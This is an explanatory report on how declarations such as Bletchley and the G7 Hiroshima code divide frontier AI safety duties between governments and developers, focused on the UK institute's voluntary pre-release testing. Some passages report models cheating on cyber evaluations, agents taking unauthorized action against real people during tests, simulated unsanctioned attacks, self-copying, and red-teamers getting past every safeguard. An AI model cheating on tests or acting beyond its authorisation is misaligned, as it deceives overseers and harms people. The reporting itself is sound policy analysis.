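# Shared responsibility between governments and developers for frontier AI safety in international declarations

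## What sharing responsibility can mean, and how to tell whether a text assigns it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems people build on them. Because the models are general-purpose, one that drafts letters and summarises patient notes can also write code for breaking into other people's computers. Only a few developers train such models, most of them companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the French firm Mistral AI. A developer has its headquarters in one country and customers in many, so its home government can regulate it directly, while most of the people its models might harm live under other governments.

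Since the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, governments have published several joint statements on frontier AI safety, and companies have signed some of them. In the newest, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories reaffirm their "common responsibility" for building advanced AI that is safe. These texts are declarations, which are published statements of shared aims or promises. A government or company that ignores one has broken its word, but no court will enforce the promise as such, because declarations are not legally binding.

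Shared responsibility generally means that several actors must each do something to prevent one harm, and may each have to answer for it. This is broad enough that two governments can sign the same sentence about responsibility with different ideas of what they agreed to, partly because the word has several ordinary meanings.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose a criminal group uses a frontier model to find a flaw in a hospital's remote-access software and write code to exploit it. The group locks the patient records and demands a ransom, and surgeons cancel a week of operations. Who is responsible?

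If responsibility means having caused the harm, the criminals are the most responsible. The developer may have contributed too, if it released the model without safeguards that would have blocked the request. The hospital may also have contributed, if it left a known flaw open for months, but its carelessness does not reduce the developer's contribution.

Having a task is different from causing harm. Suppose the developer had the job of testing the model for hacking skill before release, a national cybersecurity agency had the job of warning hospitals about the flaw, and the hospital's own technicians had the job of installing the fix. Although the agency did not cause the attack, it can still have failed at its task, but only if someone had given it that task.

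Responsibility can also mean accountability, which is the duty to explain oneself to someone entitled to ask. The health minister answers to parliament for the cancelled operations despite never having worked on the network. The developer's chief executive may have to answer to a regulator or, where no law provides for one, only to customers and the press.

Last, somebody has to pay for the harm, and it may be none of the people above. An insurer might pay, or the hospital might bear the loss itself if the criminals are out of reach and the developer owes it nothing. Lawmakers can change who pays, and people who study AI want changes in opposite directions. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a model bill for American states that treats frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. The bill would also authorise joint and several liability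 along the value chain. This generally lets an injured party claim the whole sum from any one of the liable parties, which must then recover the others' shares. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes nearly the reverse. Private bodies under government oversight would certify developers that opt in, and those developers would gain protection from civil claims when customers misuse their models. In the hospital case, a certified developer would have taken on extra tasks but would have less to pay.

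It is even harder to settle who pays if the hospital and the developer are in different countries. Tran (2026) finds in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that researchers on responsible AI have worked much more on preventing harm than on what happens afterwards, and that the rules on liability and compensation across borders are especially limited.

A declaration can assign tasks, specify to whom each signatory must explain its actions and, if the signatories are willing, set out who pays for harm, but it cannot determine who will cause a future harm.

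### Three models from outside AI

The closest precedent for sharing responsibility between governments and AI developers is probably the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. Under the principles, states have a duty to protect people against human rights abuse by third parties, including companies, and must take "appropriate steps" to prevent, investigate, punish and redress it. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means they should avoid infringing them and should address any harm in which they are involved. The principles deliberately use "must" for states and "should" for companies.

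This design is useful because the two responsibilities are independent. A company's responsibility goes beyond obeying local law, and it exists whether or not its government can or will do its part. It also does not reduce the government's responsibility. In the hospital case, the developer would be responsible for testing the model even if no law required it, and the government could not excuse itself by saying it had trusted the developer to test.

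The principles also base what a company should do on how it is involved in a harm. A company that causes a harm should stop. One that contributes should stop contributing and use its leverage, meaning its ability to change the behaviour of the others contributing to the harm. If a harm is only linked to its products through a business partner, the company should still use what leverage it has, try to gain more if it has too little, and consider ending the relationship. If a reseller had built the model into a hacking tool and sold that tool to the criminals, for example, the developer would have considerable leverage because it could cut off the reseller's access.

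Under the principles, companies whose operations carry risks of severe harm should report formally on how they address those risks, with enough information for outsiders to judge the response. But the principles create no new obligations in international law, and they keep a company's responsibility separate from legal liability, which they leave largely to national law. The state's duty is also limited, because it is a standard of conduct. A state is not automatically responsible for what a company does, only for failing to take appropriate steps, and it generally has discretion over which steps to take.

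The law of state responsibility is stricter and covers fewer actors. According to the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when an act or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. A promise in a non-binding declaration is not such an obligation, so breaking it is not, on its own, a wrongful act.

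The first condition excludes most conduct by private companies, which does not normally count as the state's unless the company was acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The commission's articles deal only with states. *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues, 2020) later covered cases where several states or international organisations contribute to a single injury that cannot be divided between them. Frontier AI poses a very similar problem, but the principles do not cover developers.

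International law reaches companies indirectly through due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable care that activities under its control do not cause serious harm elsewhere. The fullest recent statement of this duty is the International Court of Justice's July 2025 advisory opinion on states' obligations to one another over greenhouse gas emissions. Many of those emissions come from private firms, and some participants argued that states therefore could not be held responsible for them. The court replied that states must regulate private actors with due diligence, and that a state that fails to do so is responsible for its own failure, not for the firms' emissions.

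The court also distinguished responsibility for a wrongful act from the duty to make reparation, which the word "responsible" tends to blur. Responsibility requires a wrongful act attributable to a state, but not damage. Reparation, which includes compensation, requires damage and a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the act and the damage. If several states are at fault, an injured state may pursue each separately, and none is excused merely because there were other causes. Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025) notes that the opinion creates no direct obligations for companies under international law.

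It is debatable how much of this applies to AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a state must address threats to life abroad that originate in its territory, and that because human rights bodies have already applied this duty to environmental damage, it "clearly" applies to AI development too. That seems a little hasty. The climate court could draw on treaties in which states had accepted specific duties, and on data showing each state's share of total emissions. Nothing comparable exists for the risks of AI models. Luo (2026), writing about companies that rent out computing power, is more careful. Luo asks how states could meet their own duty of due diligence, where they have one, by regulating these companies in proportion to the risk and to how much control each company has, and does not argue that the companies themselves owe a general duty of due diligence under international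 law.

So if the hospital and the developer were in different countries, the hospital's government could complain that the developer's government had failed to require testing, but not that it had carried out the attack. The hospital's government would have to show that the other government had a duty to require testing. To get compensation, it would also have to show that the missing rule led to the cancelled operations, even though a criminal gang made its own decision to attack.

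The third model comes from political philosophy. Dennis Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) describes the "problem of many hands". Many officials contribute in many ways to what a modern state does, which makes it hard to say that any one of them is morally responsible for the result. Thompson argues that it is better to ask what each person contributed and whether they did so willingly. He rejects two common alternatives, holding the person at the top responsible for everything and blaming the organisation as a whole, because he thinks both distort the idea of responsibility.

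Philosophers have since argued over how serious the problem is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think that people have been too quick to conclude that responsibility goes missing in principle when several people act together. In related work, they distinguish a responsibility void, where people jointly bring about an outcome and none of them is responsible for it, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. The hospital attack looks more like fragmented responsibility, since the hospital may answer for how far the intruders got and the developer for how little skill they needed. A void is hard to find in a crime, because the criminal is responsible. It is easier to imagine a void when a model does damage that nobody intended and everybody involved had followed the rules of the day.

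Recent work on AI describes both patterns. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds a many-hands problem in how the European Union's AI Act treats agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Different companies develop, deploy and operate agents, so knowledge and control are divided and no participant sees the whole risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey of experts conducted in several rounds, with 272 participants. They assigned primary responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors such as regulators, but also rated deployers, infrastructure providers and users as moderately to highly responsible for many risks. The paper warns that spreading responsibility this widely can produce an "accountability sink", in which no one takes responsibility because so many share it. It proposes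 keeping primary responsibility with developers and governance actors and treating everyone else as extra layers of defence. It adds that the survey data cannot show how best to hold each group accountable.

### Six questions to ask of a text

If the danger is that a shared duty ends up as nobody's duty, then the thing to look for in a declaration is whether a reader could tell, later, who had failed to do what. Six questions bring this out:

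- Who must act?
- What must they do?
- By when?
- To what standard?
- Who checks?
- What follows if they fail?

An invented example of a vague clause is "Governments and developers share responsibility for the timely and appropriate testing of frontier AI."

The precise one is longer: "At least 30 days before release, the developer of a frontier model will test it against the ten practice networks that its home government's AI safety institute maintains, and will send the institute the results. The institute will repeat the test and publish its findings within 20 days. If the model breaks into more than two networks, the developer will hold back release until new safeguards bring the number down to two. The host of the next summit will publish the name of any developer or institute that misses a step." (An AI safety institute is a government body that tests frontier AI and researches its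 risks.)

| Question | Vague clause | Precise clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Governments and developers in general | The model's developer and its home government's institute |
| What must they do? | "Testing", of an unknown kind | Run a set test, repeat it, publish the findings, delay release if necessary |
| By when? | "Timely" | 30 days before release; 20 days for the institute |
| To what standard? | "Appropriate" | Break-ins to no more than two of ten networks |
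| Who checks? | No answer | The institute checks the developer; the summit host checks both |
| What follows if they fail? | No answer | Delayed release, or public naming |

The precise clause still shares responsibility between a government and a company. It does so by giving each its own job.

A precise promise in a declaration is no more binding than a vague one. Many statutes are binding even though they require "reasonable" care and leave the details to a judge. A loose standard such as "appropriate" testing can therefore work tolerably well if the text also names someone who decides what is appropriate.

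A precise clause can still be a bad one. The ten practice networks might be very different from a hospital's, a developer could train its model to do badly on those ten, and the limit of two is arbitrary. The clause also doesn't entitle the hospital to any payment. The six questions test only whether a text assigns responsibility, not whether it assigns the right things to the right people.

### The arguments for and against vague wording

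People who defend vague wording usually argue first that it attracts more signatures. In their view, every exact number gives some government a reason not to sign, and a country without an AI safety institute cannot honestly sign a clause that requires one. Their best example is the UN Guiding Principles. Mende's *The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011)* describes how a controversial debate ended in a text that the Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously, and calls the result both a landmark and an intermediary step. The text created no new legal obligations. This soft wording is unlikely to have reduced support, though it is hard to prove that it won the votes.

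But soft wording can also lose signatures. ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI* (2025) reports that the United Kingdom did not sign a statement backed by 60 countries and organisations at the Paris summit in February 2025, saying the text did not go far enough on national security.

A better argument for flexible wording, perhaps, is that the technology changes faster than declarations can be revised. A test that distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones this year may not work next year, and renegotiating a text with dozens of signatories is slow. Developers also differ. Under the UN principles, every company has the same responsibility, but the means of meeting it vary with the company's size and the severity of the harm it could do. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) similarly calls for requirements that match each actor's role and resources,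 but it also calls for a clear division of responsibilities, so it supports flexible wording only up to a point.

Defenders also see vague texts as a step towards law. The report that introduced the UN principles, quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, described endorsement as a common platform for step-by-step progress that would not rule out other developments later. Voluntary standards can gain some legal weight even before a legislature acts. American courts decide negligence cases by asking what reasonable care would have been, and a widely accepted standard is evidence of that. But a judge has to be able to compare what the company did with the standard, and "timely and appropriate" is too vague to allow much of a comparison.

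Critics of vague wording point to incentives. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that everybody does too little to prepare a joint response for when prevention fails, because the benefits go to everybody while the costs fall on whoever prepares. A general statement of shared responsibility doesn't change who bears those costs. The paper proposes that the actors commit in advance and show each other if-then plans that state which signals would trigger which actions and how they would decide. Competition makes the problem worse. In the Delphi study, the experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from competitive dynamics and from governance failure at 14 to 17% if things carry on as they are, and the study notes that a cautious developer may lose ground to its rivals. Such a developer has a reason to interpret a vague promise as requiring as little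 as possible.

Vagueness also makes it harder to assign blame. Under the vague clause, the developer and the government can each point to the other's share of the responsibility after the hospital attack, and both will have read the text correctly.

The remaining objection is that nobody can test a vague promise. Deccan Herald's 2025 opinion piece *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough* criticized the summit for setting no deadline for binding international law and no clear capability thresholds that would trigger further audits. Vagueness matters more in a declaration than in a statute because no court enforces a declaration. About the only penalty for breaking one is embarrassment, and it is difficult to embarrass a signatory when nobody can show that it broke its promise.

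## Bletchley, November 2023: developers answer for safety and governments take on testing

The UK government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Two texts on responsibility came out of the summit. On the first day, governments alone agreed the Bletchley Declaration. On the second, a smaller group of governments met the leading AI companies, and the British chair published a statement about testing models for safety.

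### The Declaration

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union backed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). No company was a party to it. The countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

In the central passage, the governments affirmed that "actors developing frontier AI capabilities" have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making their systems safe, through safety testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". Responsibility here means having a task, and the governments did not discuss who should pay if a system causes harm. In one weakly worded sentence on accountability, they encouraged "all relevant actors" to be open and accountable about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities, which a developer could do by publishing a plan,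 whether or not the plan worked.

The developers promised nothing in this text, so a company that tested nothing after November 2023 would have failed to meet the expectations of 28 governments but broken no promise made here. The governments mostly promised to work together. They "resolve" to cooperate on frontier risks and to support an international network of researchers, and they intend to build "respective risk-based policies" that may differ from country to country. None of them promised to make its own developers test anything. The governments used their strongest language about companies rather than themselves, the reverse of the UN Guiding Principles.

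Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI governance, read the passage more broadly in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), placing the strong responsibility on both well-resourced technology companies and the governments of the countries that house them. This makes sense as policy, but it is a generous reading of the text. A government is not obviously "developing" frontier AI merely because OpenAI has its headquarters on its territory.

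### The Safety Testing statement

The second text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), has fewer governments behind it than the Declaration but includes companies. The governments were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, plus the European Union. China, India and sixteen other backers of the Declaration were not among them. It also names ten companies, counting Google and Google DeepMind separately, although they belong to the same corporate group: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Nobody signed the statement, which is the chair's record of what the participants "recognised" and "acknowledged".

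The participants called the safety of frontier AI a "shared responsibility", mainly between those who develop the systems and those who deploy them. Developers are to devise and run safety tests and find technical ways to reduce risks and fix vulnerabilities. Deployers and users are responsible for using the systems safely. Governments are separately responsible for the "overall framework for AI in their countries", including standards. They also recognise an "increasing role" in seeing that someone outside the company evaluates frontier models before and after deployment. They plan to invest in their own testing capacity, "depending on their circumstances", and to share results with other countries where a model will be deployed, if they can do so safely.

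A government's role in external evaluations covers models developed in its own country. The US government has this role for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The participants added that other governments remain responsible for protecting their own citizens, but did not specify any right for them to test foreign models. That omission hardly mattered in 2023 but mattered a good deal in September 2026.

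The companies' promise to hand over unreleased models is in the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), published the same day as the statement, although people usually assume it is in the statement itself. The companies agreed to "support the next iteration of their models to undergo appropriate independent evaluation and testing". The UK also "welcomed commitments" from them to let its new institute test models before deployment. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was firmer in the press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), announcing a "historic agreement" and saying that companies should not be left to "mark their own homework". Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, was cooler in the same release, warning that voluntary commitments would not mean much "without more accountability".

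| Question | Bletchley Declaration | Safety Testing statement |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Developers above all, though "all actors have a role to play" | Developers, deployers, users and governments |
| What must they do? | Developers test and evaluate; governments cooperate on research and policy | Developers test and fix; deployers and users use systems safely; governments set the framework and see that outsiders evaluate |
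| By when? | No date, except a hope to meet again in 2024 | Before and after deployment; the UK institute to be ready for the next generation of models |
| To what standard? | "Appropriate" | International standards where any exist; shared ones "in due course" |
| Who checks? | No answer | Governments oversee checks on developers; nobody checks governments |
| What follows if they fail? | No answer | No answer |

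The statement is clearly better than the other text at setting out who does what, and it provides for a check on the developers' work. Neither text answers the last question, though the Chair's Summary lists proposals that participants put off to the next summits, in South Korea and France. One was to give the voluntary commitments a legal footing. Another was a set of "gates", under which a sufficiently capable model would count as dangerous until someone had proved it safe. Participants also discussed letting governments test models during training and set limits on how often a model may fail. Any of these proposals would have made the text more precise, but presumably harder to agree on in two days.

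### From promise to testing, 2023 to 2025

The UK launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said it would work "in lockstep" with an American one. By February 2024 the British institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, had begun testing advanced systems before deployment, according to its blog.

Testing caused friction almost at once. China Daily (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported that people close to the companies wanted the institute to speed up, and that no law obliged the companies to delay or change a product because of its tests. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, answered that companies had agreed to government testing before release and that the institute was putting this into practice. That spring Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not satisfy a separate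 tester in every country, and that Meta dealt mainly with the American institute. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark liked the idea of testing before deployment but thought it very hard to do.

Later in 2024 a committee of British MPs complained that the institute had been unable to get access to some developers' models. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused, and regarded a refusal as a breach of the summit agreement. A refusal is difficult to reconcile with the Chair's Summary, but it is compatible with the wording of the Safety Testing statement, in which companies only recognised the importance of collaborating. That loose wording would have given any named company a decent defence.

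Written agreements helped governments test models. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share access to them. Later that year OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums of understanding that gave the American institute access to new models before and after their public release, according to Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government*. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published the results in November and December 2024. Joint tests partly address Clegg's complaint, because the developer deals with two governments at once.

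*UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all come forward by then. The institute still had no statutory powers, but the government had promised legislation that officials expected would make it easier to work with more companies.

Both institutes changed their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute on 14 February. The government said the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In 2023, the Chair's Summary had placed bias and misinformation within the institute's remit. The change was smaller in practice, since the institute has continued to publish work on political persuasion, chatbots' answers to voters and people's emotional reliance on AI. The American institute became the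 Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and also continued to test models.

### How a test before release works

British law does not require testing, so each test starts with an arrangement between the institute and the developer. The developer gives the institute's staff access to an unreleased model, which may not be the final version. In November 2025, for example, the institute described testing a "pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5 for signs that the model would act against people's intentions.

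The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes how the institute tests models. The cheapest tests are sets of questions or short hacking puzzles that software can mark. In longer tasks, the model might have to write a full laboratory protocol, which graders score. Agent tasks give the model tools to use in a simulated setting, such as a practice computer network. Specialists also try to persuade or trick the model into bypassing its safeguards. In the most expensive studies, some volunteers attempt a task with the model's help and others without it, so that the institute can measure how much difference the model makes. The institute generally runs each automated task ten times per model, since a model that fails once may well succeed on the next attempt.

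The results can be hard to interpret. A low score can mean that the model lacks a skill or that the testers gave it too little computing time to show it, and the institute has found that allowing more time changes the measured capability. In July 2026 it also reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Resolving these problems takes time, and a developer with a launch date has reason to want results quickly.

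The government and the developer see the results first, and until the end of 2025 they were often the only ones who saw them. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute said it had so far shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. It also withholds the details of its most sensitive tasks, which is sensible because a published test of bioweapons knowledge could help people seeking such weapons.

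The government also keeps secret which models the institute has received. When an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given it early access to their latest models, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to give a "running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities. He added that the institute aims to publish results where it can (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). So if the institute has published nothing about a model, an outsider cannot tell whether the developer refused access, the institute had other priorities, or a worrying report remains unpublished. The answer also does not name any companies that refused access, which MPs had asked for in 2024.

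The institute cannot stop a release. The government said from the beginning, in a 2023 passage quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, that the institute would not declare any system "safe" and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". If the institute had tested the model in the hospital example and found that it could write the attack code, it could have told the developer and suggested a fix. The developer could then have made the fix, postponed the launch or gone ahead anyway, guided by its own safety policy, of the kind companies promised at Seoul in May 2024. In June 2026 the American government did cut off access to frontier models, using export controls.

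The tests are still useful, because developers would usually rather learn about a flaw from the institute than from the press. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before deployment.

### What the UK institute has found

By December 2025 the institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems. The best models completed just over 10% of the hacking tasks it rates as apprentice-level in early 2024, and about half by late 2025. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could finish tasks that usually need more than ten years of human experience. It also tested whether models could copy themselves onto other computers in simplified conditions, and their success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute had not seen a model try to copy itself spontaneously.

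In biology, the institute asked people without scientific training to write protocols for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Those with access to a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet. Writing a feasible protocol is much less than making the experiment work, though the institute did check some AI-written protocols in a laboratory.

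Its findings on safeguards are probably the most useful to developers. It compared two models released six months apart and found that, for some types of malicious request, experts needed about 40 times as much effort to get past the newer model's safeguards. But it still got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

These figures cover models released up to October 2025, and capabilities have advanced since. In the December 2025 report, the institute estimated that the length of hacking task a model can complete was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026 it said that the length was doubling "every few months" and that the pace had increased. In April 2026 it tested a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which became the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

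The institute also tests models that anyone can download, which doesn't require the developer's permission. In July 2026 it reported that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute and CAISI jointly assessed another open model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models at hacking. The institute therefore needs more than pre-release access to American models to follow the risk, though that access is what shows it which capabilities are coming next.

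The institute suspended its highest-risk cyber tests in the summer of 2026, after agents it was testing took unauthorized action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had tightened its controls and could resume most testing by the start of October.

### The network and the partnership with Canada

The Bletchley participants had also said that governments would work towards shared testing methods. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the same ten countries and the EU took this up in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which refers to the Safety Testing statement and announces an ambition to form a network. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) launched in San Francisco that November, with founding members from Australia, Canada,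 the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Germany and Italy had backed both earlier statements but were not founding members in their own right. Kenya became a founding member without having backed either statement.

Members of the network have run joint testing exercises. In one, published in July 2025, they tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats, with the aim of improving testing methods. Testers in different countries may set up the same agent differently or disagree about what counts as a failure, and one country's results are of little use to another until they resolve those differences.

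In December 2025 the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) pointed out the omission, though the new name describes the work fairly well. When the members met in Seoul in July 2026, they issued a document on best practice in evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. Better methods contribute to the shared standards that governments promised "in due course", but they do not settle which government tests a given model or when it must pass on the results.

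Bilateral agreements might have settled this, and the UK has made several, including with Germany and Australia in 2026. The most recent, on 13 October 2026, renewed a partnership on AI safety science that the UK and Canada announced in May 2024. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two countries will work on compatible security standards and regularly exchange information about frontier capabilities, emerging risks and test methods. They can share sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the US, Australia and New Zealand.

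The partnership is vaguer about joint work. The two governments are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Three years earlier, in the 2023 Safety Testing statement, governments including these two used the same verb about skills exchanges and secondments. The announcement contains no deadline and no task for any developer. Canada gains most if British testers have something to share, which depends on companies in a third country.

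### Testing by invitation

The arrangement came under strain on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected partners without first giving it to the British institute, although it had reportedly given comparable American bodies access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the Financial Times' description of this as the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. That description is hard to reconcile with the MPs' complaint of 2024, but this was at least the first time since access had become routine. The UK government pointed out that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

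Three weeks later, reports suggested that the decision might not have been Anthropic's alone. Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US officials had tested them, as Stan (2026) summarises in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and gave this reason for the order: "Because they're American companies". The request reportedly covered Claude Opus 5.5 and two new GPT-6 models, all launched on 22 September, as Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed itself and that developers could again give Britain early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) presented the reversal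 as a sign of a softer American line.

The American request was within the US role under Bletchley's Safety Testing statement. The US was arranging evaluations of models developed in its own country, and it had promised to share results only where it judged this safe and appropriate. The British claim to test the same models rested on the companies' commitments in the Chair's Summary, and their own government had now asked the companies to wait.

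To critics, the episode confirmed an old objection to voluntary testing. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute which relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and called for mandatory testing. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought it "unserious" to base a British AI strategy on the institute for more than another two years. Developers with troubling models have the most reason to withhold them. Dependence on voluntary access can do harm even while access continues, because testers who need another invitation have some reason to be lenient.

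There is little public sign so far that the institute has been lenient. On 28 September, while the White House's request still stood, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. But outsiders cannot check what the institute leaves unpublished, so this is only weak reassurance.

Supporters of the voluntary approach can correctly reply that it took effect sooner than a law could have. The institute was testing unreleased models within about three months of the summit and tested 16 models in its first year. In November 2024 the government was still promising legislation, and in November 2026, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's account, the institute still had no power to compel access. If Sunak had waited for a statute in 2023, Britain might have gone three years without either the law or the tests. Starting early also let the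 institute learn which tests were worth running, whereas a law written in 2023 could easily have required the wrong ones.

Speed was a good reason to begin with voluntary access, but it is a much weaker reason to continue without a law. The institute's own officials said in 2024 that legislation would help them reach more companies. A legal duty would also make it clear when a developer had refused access, which the government currently will not disclose.

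However, a British law would not have solved the problem of September 2026. Parliament could make testing by the institute a condition of releasing a model in Britain. A developer facing both that law and a request from Washington could comply with both by launching later in Britain, or not at all. British testers would then lose their early access to the model, and British hospitals would still have to defend themselves against anyone abroad using it.

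## The G7 Hiroshima Process: governments write the code and companies report on themselves

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) published a longer and more practical list of what developers should do. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union takes part in its meetings. The talks were called the Hiroshima AI Process because Japan, which held the G7 presidency that year, had started them at the Hiroshima summit in May.

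### The code of conduct

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* contains eleven actions. The governments wrote the code and "call on" organisations to follow it voluntarily while governments work on more lasting and detailed rules, for which they set no date. As in the UN Guiding Principles, states "must" meet their human rights obligations and companies "should" act in line with international frameworks. The governments gave themselves one new task, to propose tools for monitoring whether organisations follow the code. They would do this with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies.

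The code is much more specific about testing than the Bletchley Declaration. It says developers should test systems at several points in their life, particularly before release, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. They should pay attention, "as appropriate", to a list of dangers that includes help with biological and nuclear weapons, hacking, models that copy themselves, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city. The testing is meant to ensure that systems do not pose "unreasonable risks", which the governments did not define.

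Under the code, developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release. They should also "work towards" reporting incidents to other developers, governments and the public, and share information with the relevant authorities "as appropriate". The governments did not define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one. If the developer in the hospital example found from its own records that criminals had used its model, it could call the police that afternoon or wait three months, and in either case argue that it had followed the code.

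The action on security covers model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Under the code, developers should keep weights in an "appropriately secure environment" with limited access, and guard against disloyal staff as carefully as they do when protecting their most valuable trade secrets. This is a decent minimum for a company that protects its secrets well. But a company protects trade secrets according to what it would lose itself, and the theft of a dangerous model could harm other people far more than the company.

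The action on publishing is the easiest for an outsider to check. Developers should publish a transparency report for every "new significant release", covering the model's capabilities and limits, the safety evaluations and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Anyone can see whether a report exists, but the developer decides which releases are significant and how much detail to give.

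All eleven actions apply "in a manner that is commensurate to the risks". This makes sense because the code is open to universities and small firms as well as to OpenAI. But it also leaves the developer to estimate the risk, choose measures to match and decide whether they were enough. This is slightly circular for testing, because a developer that believes its model is poor at hacking has a reason to test it lightly, and light testing is unlikely to correct that belief if it is wrong.

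### What the OECD asks and what it checks

The governments kept their promise on monitoring. According to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), they asked the OECD to find ways to monitor voluntary use of the code, in line with a declaration G7 ministers made at Trento in March 2024. The OECD ran a pilot that summer and launched a reporting framework on 7 February 2025. This is monitoring only in a loose sense, since each organisation answers questions about itself and the OECD publishes the answers.

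The first questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had seven sections, with a free-text box for nearly every answer. Version 2.0, which the OECD launched in Paris on 28 May 2026, mixes tick-boxes with written answers. It also marks which questions suit model developers and which suit firms that build applications on models or only use them.

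Some of the new questions in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* directly concern frontier safety. The OECD asks organisations how they set the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes "unreasonable", which leaves companies to define a word that the governments left undefined in 2023. Organisations without formal thresholds may instead describe how they make such decisions. The OECD also asks who has the authority to deploy a model and on what evidence, and whether test environments are cut off from outside networks.

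Another question is whether any national AI safety institute helps identify an organisation's risks. A company's answer may disclose something that the British government keeps secret. But a bare "yes" would not reveal which model the institute saw or when.

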